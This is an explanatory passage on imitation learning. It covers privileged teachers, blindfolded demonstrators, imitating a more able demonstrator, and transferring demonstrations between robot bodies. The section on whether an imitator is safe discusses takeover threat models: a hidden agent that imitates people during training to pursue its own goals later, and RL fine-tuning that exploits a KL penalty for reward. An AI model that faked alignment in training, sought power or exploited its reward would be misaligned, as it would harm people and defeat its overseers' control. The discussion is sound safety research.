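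Much of the solution came from the designers, though. They told the agent which situations were safe to explore and gave it the correct rule for updating its beliefs. They also set the range of possible rewards, from −100 to 10. The demonstrator never opens the tiger's door, so her recordings cannot show how bad opening it is. Somebody would have to supply all of this for a fruit-picking robot or a car.

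### Training a teacher that the learner can follow

In robotics the demonstrator is often a policy that engineers have trained in a simulator, with full information, for the sole purpose of teaching. They can train it differently. (People can adjust their own demonstrations in a similar spirit, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "meeting halfway".)

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the teacher by reinforcement learning, but deduct a penalty wherever the student would act differently. The teacher maximises

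$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty affects the teacher in two ways. It steers the teacher away from situations in which the student could not follow, and within each situation it pulls the teacher's action towards the student's.

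Training repeats three phases. First, the teacher acts and collects its penalised reward. Next, the teacher's network updates. Finally, the student learns to match the teacher on a small sample of situations for which the simulator has also produced camera images. Producing an image at every step would be slow, so the first two phases replace the student with a "proxy student", a network that predicts the student's action from the teacher's observations.

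In a simple maze, the teacher can tell the safe path from lava, but the student can't. An ordinary teacher takes the short route through the maze, and its students walk into the lava. The penalised teacher goes around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test.

A harder test involved a simulated drone that had to avoid pillars. The teachers knew where every pillar was and succeeded over 98% of the time, whichever way the drone was facing. A student with a forward-facing camera succeeded 5% of the time after behaviour cloning and 8% after DAgger. With the new method, the teacher learned to face the way it was flying, which kept the pillars in view, and the student succeeded 46% of the time. A version in which the student and teacher shared the last layer of their networks, but the student had no influence on the teacher, reached 38%, so most of the improvement did not come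 from adapting the teacher. Messikommer and colleagues trained each version only three times.

Adapting the teacher made a clearer difference when a robot arm had to open a drawer, raising the student's success rate from 61% to 88%. The student did better because the teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. With adaptation, the success rate ranged from 77% to 95% depending on $\lambda$. Without the deduction from the reward, which discouraged the teacher from entering difficult situations, success fell from 88% to 74%. The deduction was not enough by itself, since success fell to 47% and varied enormously between runs without the direct pull on the teacher's actions.

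Guided Policy Optimization, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the teacher closer still. Its basic loop has four steps:

1. The teacher acts, using full information.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher a little.
3. The learner imitates the improved teacher.
4. The teacher goes back to the learner's policy, and the loop starts again.

Li and colleagues use an example with two doors to explain why the teacher's progress is discarded every time. A prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and it is worth 2 points behind the left door and 1 point behind the right. A fully trained teacher always opens the correct door. Its imitator, which can't see where the prize is, opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 points on average. It would average 1 point by always opening the left door.

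Now suppose that teacher and learner both start by opening the left door with probability 0.5. After one small update, the teacher opens it with probability 0.6 when the prize is on the left and 0.45 when it is on the right. The first change is twice as large because the prize on the left is twice as large. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it copies the average, 0.525. The teacher then restarts from 0.525 in both cases, and the next round makes the learner still more likely to open the left door. The learner is still copying an average, but the size of each small improvement depends on the reward, whereas a fully trained teacher's choices don't reflect how large the prizes are.

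Li and colleagues proved that, with exact updates, the learner improves just as if it had used reinforcement learning itself. The teacher is still useful because full information makes the effect of each action easier to estimate, so the learner gets a steadier signal than it would from trial and error with a poor view. In practice, they reset the teacher only partly, letting it stay slightly ahead of the learner within a set KL divergence, and they usually also train the learner with some reinforcement learning.

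The tests used simulated robots with joint velocities hidden and noise added to the other readings. Two versions of the method generally outperformed all the alternatives. Methods that relied on a teacher trained beforehand did well on only two of the robots, and got worse quickly as the noise increased. However, a learner that only imitated its guided teacher generally did worse than one trained by reinforcement learning that used full information only to estimate how well the learner was doing. On 15 memory games, the method again usually did best, but it did worse than plain reinforcement learning on some of the hardest. In those games, the learner's memory could not hold what it needed, and when the teacher was allowed to get too far ahead, the learner never caught up.

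*RAIL* limits what the teacher can know instead of penalising what it does. Two networks, called encoders, translate the teacher's view and the student's view into codes of the same form, and a single policy acts on the code. In each round:

1. The policy acts on the teacher's codes, while the simulator records both views of every moment.
2. With the policy fixed, the encoders learn to give the two views of one moment nearly the same code, and views of different moments different codes. An extra term discourages changes that would alter what the policy currently does.
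3. With the encoders fixed, reinforcement learning improves the policy.

After training, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's, and the policy stays the same. The teacher's code tends to lose information that only the teacher has, because the student's code could never match it. In a task called Corners, the goal is in one of four corners, and only the teacher's view shows which. A separate network used to predict the correct corner from the teacher's code was right 25.4% of the time, where chance is 25%, but it predicted the agent's own position correctly every time. The teacher therefore has to search for the goal, and its demonstrations show the student how to search.

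The table shows how well students did on four tasks, with success rates in the first three columns and total reward in the last. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and the student sees only the three in front. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task, and QuarterCheetah is a simulated runner that the student sees in partly masked images.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
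|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

The bottom row shows that the student needed no teacher in Corners and TunnelVision, and most of the methods that gave it one made it perform worse. RAIL's advantage is on the two harder tasks. Its teacher also lost almost no reward by knowing less, whereas the penalty in Student-Informed Teacher Training cut the teacher's reward in QuarterCheetah from 2,187 to 963.

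The encoders must stay fixed during step 3. When the experimenters let the reward update them too, the student's success rate fell to 0.28 in Corners and 0.18 in TunnelVision, while the teacher still succeeded nearly every time. Training on the reward had made the teacher's encoder keep the private information. When the experimenters gave the students the teacher's full information, the other imitation methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, so the information mismatch explains their failures. All the experiments were run in simulation, and there is no general guarantee that the code excludes private information.

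These methods all need a reward to train the teacher and a simulator that can show the same moment from both the teacher's and the learner's points of view. Engineers can't use them if they have only recordings of people or a teacher they can't retrain.

### Blindfolding a human demonstrator

A human demonstrator can't be trained with a penalty term, but designers can easily change what she sees. If they hide from her whatever information the learner will lack, the imitation gap disappears, as it did when Grislain and colleagues gave the demonstrator and learner the same limited view of a maze. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) found in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* that it can help to go further and hide things from the demonstrator that the learner *can* see.

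The researchers hid part of the scene from the people giving demonstrations but recorded it in full, so the learner trained on complete images. They wanted the learner to handle tasks that nobody had demonstrated. In a maze, for example, a demonstrator who sees the whole layout takes the shortest path. After a couple of hundred such examples, the learner has mostly memorised the route through each maze, even though it sees the whole layout too. A demonstrator who sees only the squares around her has to try corridors and turn back at dead ends, which works in any maze.

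Their theorem bounds how far the learner falls short of the best policy, averaged over all tasks, including new ones:

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{demo}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{fit}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

$R$ is the largest possible total reward and $H$ is the number of steps. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{demo}}$ measures how often the demonstrator departs from the best actions, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{fit}}$ measures how often the learner fails to reproduce the recordings. $|A|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of possible actions and policies, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations per task. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$.

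The square root term is new. In it, $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated, and $I$ is the mutual information between the task and what the demonstrator bases her actions on, which measures how much she knows about which task she is in. If there are 1,000 equally likely mazes and she can tell exactly which one she is in, $I = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If she can only tell which of ten equal groups the maze belongs to, $I = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. This is a third as large, which shrinks the square root as much as demonstrating three times as many mazes would.

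The theorem assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way after the same history, that the learner can represent her policy, and that training comes close to fitting the recordings. It also requires a finite number of actions and policies. A blindfold usually slows the demonstrator, which could raise $\mathcal{E}_{\text{demo}}$, but Zisselman and colleagues argue that this term can stay at zero if only finishing the task counts. The theorem gives an upper bound, so a smaller $I$ improves the guarantee without necessarily improving the learner's performance.

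In the experiments, the learner did better when it copied people who saw less. In a video game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, people with a full view took 29 steps on average and blindfolded people took 52. The researchers trained one learner on 2,000 full-view demonstrations and another on 2,000 blindfolded ones, from 100 mazes, and tested both on new mazes, where finding the cheese scores 10. The first learner scored 3.35 on average and the second scored 6.37. The blindfolded demonstrations were longer and so contained more data, so the researchers trained a third learner on 4,608 full-view demonstrations, which had slightly more steps in total than the blindfolded ones. It scored only 3.65.

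People then steered a real robot arm to push pegs of different shapes into matching holes. A program blindfolded them by masking the hole in the camera image. They had to turn the peg until it fitted, and for most shapes they took about twice as long as without the mask. In one experiment the robot trained on a square and a star, then tried two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse. Some demonstrators saw random noise over the whole image instead of the mask.

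| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Mild noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Stronger noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Strongest noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

With the hole masked, success on the new shapes rose from about one in five to nearly every attempt. The robot also did better on the shapes it had trained on, probably because searching motions make up for small errors in lighting and control. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. The researchers also didn't repeat their check on the amount of data. They matched the number of demonstrations but not their length, so some of the gain may come from longer recordings.

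Blindfolding needs no reward and works with any imitation method, provided that the learner has a memory, because it must remember what has already failed as it searches. Blindfolded demonstrators take longer and sometimes perform worse. Under the strongest noise, they failed in 42% of their attempts, and the robot that copied them did worse on the training shapes than one that copied people with a clear view. Zisselman and colleagues have no general rule for how much to hide, and each new task may need a different blindfold.

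## Copying a demonstrator who has more ability

A learner that sees everything the demonstrator sees may still be unable to do what she does. In Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. She stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over almost exactly as she does.

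The most useful robot would stack the blocks slowly every time. But by many natural definitions of a good copy, the best imitator would fail every time, because failing is the only thing that both the demonstrator and the robot do.

### Why the closest copy fails

To put numbers on this, suppose the demonstrator occasionally stacks slowly, with a small probability $\epsilon$. She fails with probability 0.05 and stacks fast the rest of the time. The robot stacks slowly with probability $x$, which training can change, and fast with some tiny probability $\delta$, which training cannot change. It fails with the remaining probability, $1-\delta-x$. (Neither probability can be exactly zero. With $\delta = 0$ the forward KL divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, and with $\epsilon = 0$ the reverse KL divergence is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly.)

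The part of the forward KL divergence that depends on $x$ is

$$-\epsilon \ln x - 0.05 \ln(1-\delta-x)$$

and for reverse KL it is

$$x \ln\frac{x}{\epsilon} + (1-\delta-x)\ln\frac{1-\delta-x}{0.05}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the same condition in both cases, that $x/\epsilon = (1-\delta-x)/0.05$. Since $\delta$ is tiny,

$$x \approx \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + 0.05}$$

If the demonstrator stacks slowly once and fails fifty times in a thousand attempts, the closest robot stacks slowly about 2% of the time and fails the other 98%. In effect, the robot discards every recording it can't reproduce and copies the proportions in the rest.

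The table compares this robot with one that is slow but as reliable as the demonstrator, for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

| Robot | Stacks slowly | Fails | KL, demonstrator first | KL, robot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest copy | 2% | 98% | 12.91 | 2.98 |
| Slow but reliable | 95% | 5% | 13.05 | 6.51 |

Both forward divergences are large because in 95% of her attempts the demonstrator does something neither robot can do. This adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them depends only on her rare failures and even rarer slow stacks. If she failed only once in a thousand attempts, as often as she stacked slowly, the closest copy would stack the blocks half the time.

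Christiano mentions two other ways to define the best copy. One is to maximise the probability that robot and human do the same thing. This probability is 5% for a robot that always fails and zero for one that always stacks slowly. The other is to make the two as hard as possible to tell apart, but his conclusion about this definition needs a qualification. Suppose a judge sees one attempt, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and the human never stacks slowly. The judge can guess correctly 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise. Constant failure is the better copy only if the measure also includes how confident the judge can be, as the usual form of adversarial training does.

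A learner can have all the information it needs and still be unable to do what the demonstrator does. The robot here may know exactly where each block went and when, so a better camera wouldn't help it. In Poisoned Doors, by contrast, the learner could open any door but didn't know which one to choose. An uninformed learner like that guesses, while a less able one copies the parts of the demonstrator's behaviour it can manage, which may be her mistakes. A neural network may also be too small to compute what the demonstrator computes, as can happen when a small language model trains on a strong model's reasoning.

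In longer tasks, the learner may also fail to reach a stage from which it could copy the demonstrator. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to that point.

### Copying the result, or a rating of it

Christiano's most obvious reply is to have the robot maximise something instead of matching a distribution. It could aim for the demonstrator's outcome, a stack of blocks, and reach it in its own way. Some methods in robotics copy goals in this sense.

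Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and trains the learner to earn it, is one way to do this. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write it as a game:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

Here $J(\pi, r)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the reward function $r$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. One side looks for the reward function that gives the demonstrator the largest lead over the learner, and the learner then trains to close that gap. To save time, earlier versions of the method started the learner's practice runs from situations in the recordings. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that this wastes effort on situations the learner can never reach by itself.

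Researchers tested an alternative on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route. The robot started practice from situations that a policy within its abilities had visited. This was the only method involving practice that solved the maze, and behaviour cloning, which involves no practice, did poorly. But the starting situations came from the best policy available to the robot, so the problem had already been solved. According to the researchers' theory, any data covering the same situations should help, including imperfect attempts by a similar robot.

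Copying outcomes also requires a choice of which outcomes matter. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, but the learner can't learn to do so. The program that tries to tell them apart may classify any player who collects a star as human. A learner trained to pass this test tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in another way. The slow robot would have the same problem if it were rewarded for stacking the blocks within five seconds.

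Another option is to have a person rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, and train the learner to maximise the rating. The rater would score a slow stack well and a collapsed pile badly, because a slow stack is more like a fast stack than a collapse is. KL divergence does not capture this similarity. However, the learner may find actions that please the rater without being good. Christiano considers this approach suitable for weak systems that are unlikely to fool anyone, and imitation suitable for very capable systems that can copy people accurately. He worries about systems with uneven abilities, which might be able to manipulate a person but not to imitate her.

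### Meeting halfway

The demonstrator can also change what she does. If she deliberately stacks slowly and succeeds 95% of the time, the robot can copy her exactly. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of Christiano's essays, turns this into a procedure for cases where nobody knows in advance what the learner can do.

It has three participants. Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system that learns from him, and Eva is a second AI system that tries to tell them apart. They play repeated rounds:

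1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which is whose.
3. Hugh adjusts his behaviour to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.
4. Arthur adjusts his behaviour to look more like Hugh. He is told nothing about the task itself.
5. Eva learns from her mistakes, and the next round begins.

With the blocks, Eva would soon notice that only Hugh stacks fast, so Hugh would slow down. Since Hugh always finishes the task, a collapsed pile would then identify Arthur, and stacking slowly would become Arthur's best way to pass as Hugh. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars.

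The game ends when Eva can no longer tell Arthur and Hugh apart, when Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or when Arthur can't look like Hugh. Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so if she can't tell Arthur from Hugh, who always succeeds, Arthur must be succeeding too.

If Arthur still fails at the end, Eva must have found a way to divide the successful methods into two groups, "Hugh's" and "Arthur's", so that neither Hugh nor Arthur can learn to complete the task by any method in the other's group. When no such division exists, Christiano says the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task, meaning roughly that both can do it in the same way as far as Eva can tell.

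The intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities can be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. The blocks are an easy case because a person who can stack fast can also stack slowly. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help Hugh with harder cases. For example, Hugh could choose the point a game character should move to, and a program that moves as Arthur does could move it there.

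Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells his actions from Arthur's. If Eva is a simple classifier, he may be able to read off the rule, but if Eva is a large neural network, he would need trial and error or explanations from Eva. Running the full game for every decision would be slow, so Christiano proposes that Arthur normally act alone, with occasional random checks. In a check, the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect, Hugh chooses an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses who chose each one. Arthur therefore has to choose every action as if a check might follow.

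In the discussion under his post *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen wrote that meeting halfway seemed to combine the worst of both worlds, or at least to do no better than imitation. That seems right for a learner that could copy Hugh's normal behaviour anyway. But the slow robot nearly always fails if it learns by ordinary imitation, whereas it stacks blocks if it learns by meeting halfway.

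### Whether an imitator is safe

Christiano cares about imitation because it seems to offer a simple form of safety. A perfect copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. He argues that a difference in ability removes this guarantee, because most realistic systems won't be able to copy a person exactly in any rich domain. What they do instead depends on how training approximates the person's behavior.

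The robot in his own example is useless rather than dangerous, and it does only things that the demonstrator sometimes does. But it does them at very different rates, and the chance of a collapse rises from 5% to about 98%. By the same arithmetic, if a drone pilot lands softly 99% of the time and crashes 1% of the time, a learner that can't control the drone well enough to land softly could crash nearly every time. A useful guarantee must therefore limit how often the imitator does things that the demonstrator does rarely.

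Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind. Their learner keeps a list of policies the demonstrator might be following and weighs them by how well they explain her past actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If one candidate gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the learner in charge. The learner also asks for help less and less often over time.

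In a small simulation, the learner replaced a travel agent whose clients quit if the restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The proof requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on the list and implicitly assumes that the learner can carry out the actions it selects. The block-stacking robot doesn't meet the second condition. It could hand over to the demonstrator whenever it selected a fast stack, but then she would do 95% of the work.

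Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader and less formal argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should not make such an obvious mistake.

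Most of Cohen and Hutter's essay answers arguments that something could go wrong inside the imitator. The AI researcher David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule and seek power to satisfy it. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human plans that way, and that a system clever enough to take over the world would also notice the difference. Another argument is that a hidden agent inside the network might imitate people during training to pursue its own goals later. They answer that during training such an agent would only approve the output of the part that imitates, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler that always approves. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

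The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Christiano's argument applies to learners that can't match the demonstrator, including systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to learners advanced enough to imitate people well, so it doesn't show that it would be safe to deploy a system that copies human planning accurately but human restraint badly.

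Krueger raised a similar possibility in the comments on Cohen's post. Cohen had argued that a learner would quickly reject the idea that people are ruthless planners, because their recorded behaviour rules it out. Krueger called this a very good argument but doubted that neural networks learn so neatly. He suggested that a network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits and habits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen thinks moderate errors about human values would be harmless, because a learner would have to misjudge people grossly to treat them as indifferent to human life. Neither proposed an experiment to determine how large a partly successful imitator's errors are likely to be.

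Further training can also magnify small errors. Developers often train a language model to imitate text and then use reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why the penalty may not keep the model close to the people it imitated. Suppose that people would never act in a certain way in a new kind of situation, but the imitator has no data to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always acts that way has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues, but an infinite divergence from the people. If the behaviour earns a high reward, the reward may outweigh the penalty, so that reinforcement learning favours the behaviour.

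The theorem concerns an idealised imitator, and more training data improves the theorem's guarantee only extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. When the researchers fine-tuned a model regularised to the language model Mixtral, it exploited the fact that the imitator does not readily rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, like the one in the travel agent simulation, but they could not test this on a language model because nobody yet has a practical approximation of that imitator.

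## Transferring demonstrations between different bodies

Before a robot with a two-jaw gripper can copy a person picking up a toy duck, someone has to decide which of the robot's motions count as equivalent to the person's. Researchers call this the correspondence problem.

### What counts as the same motion

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, point out that even between two people, there can be several reasonable ways to copy an action. If a demonstrator facing you raises her left arm, you could raise your left arm or, like a mirror image, your right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, you could do the same or just get the chocolate out any way you like. When the bodies are less similar, there is more to decide about which movements correspond. Dolphins that imitated people wiggled their pectoral fins when a person waved her forearms,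 and raised their tails when she raised her legs.

The formal definition pairs up states and sequences of actions. Let $\Phi$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in which the learner's state $x$ corresponds to the demonstrator's state $y$. Let $\Psi$ be the set of pairs $(s, t)$ in which the learner's action sequence $s$ corresponds to the demonstrator's sequence $t$. Together they form a correspondence if

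$$(x,y) \in \Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t) \in \Psi \quad \Rightarrow \quad (xs,\, yt) \in \Phi$$

where $xs$ is the state that the learner reaches by carrying out $s$ from $x$. In other words, corresponding actions from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. To imitate, the learner divides the demonstration into $k$ segments and looks for the behaviour that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i, t_i), (x_i, s_i)\big)$$

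Here $d$ measures how much the two agents' states and actions differ. The choice of $d$ and $k$ determines what counts as imitation. If $d$ ignores the actions, only the states matter, and if $k$ is also 1, only the final result matters.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, illustrate this with a chess knight that imitates a queen. If the queen slides two squares to the right, the knight can reach the same square in two hops, which is a perfect copy if only the end point counts. If the knight must also visit the square in between, it needs six hops and lands on four squares that the queen never touched. They also simulated jointed arms that leave a trail of paint. An arm could copy another arm's poses, changes in joint angles or painted line, but arms with different joints generally can't match all three.

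Demonstrations don't need to be transferred between bodies if the robot performs them itself. A person can steer the robot by remote control (teleoperation) or guide its arm by hand (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020, *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*). But this is slow. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026, *EasyMimic*) needed ten minutes to record 20 teleoperated demonstrations of putting a toy duck into a bowl, but only eight to film a person doing it 100 times.

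### From a video to a robot command

A video of a person doing a task differs from what a robot needs in three ways. The first is appearance, since a network trained only on images of hands may fail on images of a gripper. The second is joints and reach, since a human arm bends in different places and can get to positions that the robot can't. The third is forces and contact. Soft fingertips hold an object differently from hard jaws, and a video doesn't record how hard the fingertips press.

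EasyMimic, whose hardware costs less than $300, converts a video into robot commands in six steps:

1. A program called HaMeR finds the hand in each frame and estimates its shape in three dimensions. It outputs 21 keypoints, such as joints and fingertips, and a mesh of 778 points that covers the hand's surface.
2. The midpoint between a thumb joint and the index finger's knuckle becomes the gripper's position. The wrist would be too far from the object, and the fingertips move relative to each other during a grasp.
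3. A plane through five keypoints on the thumb and index finger gives the gripper's orientation.
4. The distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger sets how far the gripper opens, $g = (d - d_{\min})/(d_{\max} - d_{\min})$, limited to values from 0 to 1. If 2 cm counts as closed and 10 cm as open, a distance of 4 cm opens the gripper a quarter of the way.
5. A calibration made beforehand converts the camera's coordinates into the robot's.
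6. Inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper in a given pose, produces a command for the robot's joints.

A video does not record the action $a$ that the behaviour cloning loss requires, so the gripper pose from the next frame serves as the action for the current one.

Steps 1 to 5 describe the hand's motion in terms that apply to a gripper, and step 6 closes the gap in joints. The gap in reach closes only partly. The researchers had to add a sixth joint to the arm because the original five could not turn the gripper freely, and no calculation can find joint angles for a pose that is out of reach. (Some systems, such as X-Diffusion, therefore limit what the robot learns from motions it cannot carry out.)

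To close the gap in appearance, EasyMimic paints the hand mesh over each image in random colours, so the network has to rely on the hand's shape and position instead of its skin. None of the steps closes the gap in forces and contact. The fingertip distance shows how wide the duck is, but a gripper that opens to that width may touch the duck without holding it. Only recordings of the robot itself show what happens when its gripper touches an object.

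Zhang, Xia and colleagues therefore added up to 20 teleoperated recordings per task to the 100 videos. They used both to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motion. Across four tabletop tasks, with partial credit for finishing half a task, the robot scored 0.88 out of 1. After training on robot recordings alone, it scored 0.26 with 10 recordings and 0.51 with 20.

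The researchers also tested the method on three of these tasks with parts removed. The full version scored 0.87, compared with 0.60 without the conversion of hand motion and 0.40 without the painted hands. Painting only the thumb and index finger gave 0.27, no better than painting nothing. The robot made only ten attempts at each task, so small differences mean little, but the drop from leaving the hands unpainted is large. Common failures included letting go of the duck too early and gripping a drawer handle badly.

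Robots can learn some tasks without any robot recordings. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports a robot that learned to serve bread from human video alone. It succeeded 50% of the time after training on about 7 minutes of video and 95% after 30 minutes. When trained instead on 30 minutes of teleoperated recordings, which contained more idle time and less varied movement, the same policy reached only 65%.

### Predicting the goal and planning towards it

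Retargeting maps each hand motion to a gripper motion in advance. In *Demo-JEPA*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compare only the states that the demonstrator and the robot reach, not their actions. The robot then works out its own way to reach the demonstrated states.

The comparison uses codes, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. This network learned from video by predicting codes instead of pixels, which should make it ignore irrelevant detail such as lighting. While the robot works, the system repeats four steps:

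1. A network called the Dreamer Predictor receives the robot's current camera image and two frames from the demonstration, one slightly later than the other. It predicts the code of what the robot's own camera should show once the robot has made the same progress.
2. A planner tries out many random action sequences in a world model, a network that predicts the code each sequence would lead to.
3. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats this several times.
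4. The robot acts. The system moves on to the next part of the demonstration only when the robot's new image is close enough to the goal.

In the tests, a Sawyer robot arm demonstrated for a Franka arm in simulation, and a UR5e arm did so in reality. He and colleagues compared Demo-JEPA with VPP, which bases its actions on features from a video prediction model, and XSkill, which matches the demonstration to a library of skills that both robots share.

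The table gives average success rates in per cent. For "familiar" tasks, training included both videos and robot actions. For "video only" tasks, it included videos of both robots doing the task but not the robot actions. "New" tasks did not appear in training.

| Method | Familiar, simulated | Video only, simulated | New, simulated | Familiar, real | Video only, real | New, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
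| VPP | 47 | 28 | 4 | 65 | 53 | 0 |
| XSkill | 39 | 17 | 3 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Demo-JEPA | 31 | 45 | 36 | 43 | 55 | 25 |
| Same planner, true goal | 34 | 55 | 42 | 55 | 58 | 28 |

Demo-JEPA did worst on familiar tasks, where the robot could repeat actions it had trained on, and best on new ones. In the bottom row, the planner received its goals from a recording of the Franka arm doing the task. Demo-JEPA's results are close to those in this row, so most of its failures on new tasks probably come from the planner and the world model. Translating the goal was still essential, because the planner failed at every task when it aimed directly for the code of the demonstrator's later frame.

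He and colleagues also gave the predicted goals to an ordinary cloned policy instead of to the planner. On the real robot, this raised success on familiar tasks from 43% to 65% and on "video only" tasks from 55% to 73%, but lowered it on new tasks from 25% to 15%.

The method still needs a correspondence between the two robots, because the Dreamer Predictor trains on matched videos of them. In simulation, the researchers made these videos by retargeting the Sawyer's gripper path to the Franka. The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of videos. Success on new simulated tasks fell from 36% to 27% with a fifth of the videos for every task, and to 18% with all the videos for a fifth of the tasks.

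### Reusing one robot's recordings on another

Robots with similar arms and grippers can share actions, since "move the gripper 5 cm to the left" means the same thing for each. *UniLatent* (2026) measures how much differences in the robots' appearance matter in this case. All its robots have seven joints and a two-jaw gripper, and the tasks are within each robot's reach.

The method begins with about 100,000 pairs of simulated images. Each pair shows the old and the new robot in the same scene with their grippers in the same pose. An encoder $E_S$ for the old robot's images learns to produce the code that a fixed encoder $E_T$ gives the new robot's image:

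$$L = \lVert E_S(o_S) - E_T(o_T) \rVert^2$$

A policy then trains on the old robot's demonstrations, encoded by $E_S$. On the new robot, the policy receives images encoded by $E_T$ and needs no further training if the two encoders' codes match.

In simulation, the policies trained on 300 demonstrations per task from a Franka arm and then controlled an xArm and a Sawyer without any demonstrations from either. The table gives their percentage success rates across 100 attempts.

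| Method | Close lid, xArm | Close lid, Sawyer | Cup into bowl, xArm | Cup into bowl, Sawyer | Push ball, xArm | Push ball, Sawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| General-purpose encoder | 40 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Images redrawn to show the new robot | 93 | 54 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| UniLatent | 93 | 81 | 65 | 51 | 89 | 77 |

The policy without adaptation succeeded 80% to 97% of the time on the Franka it had trained on, but almost always failed on the other arms, even though their commands had the same meaning. UniLatent averaged 76.0% success, compared with 44.5% for redrawn images. It did worst on the cup task, the only one that requires grasping.

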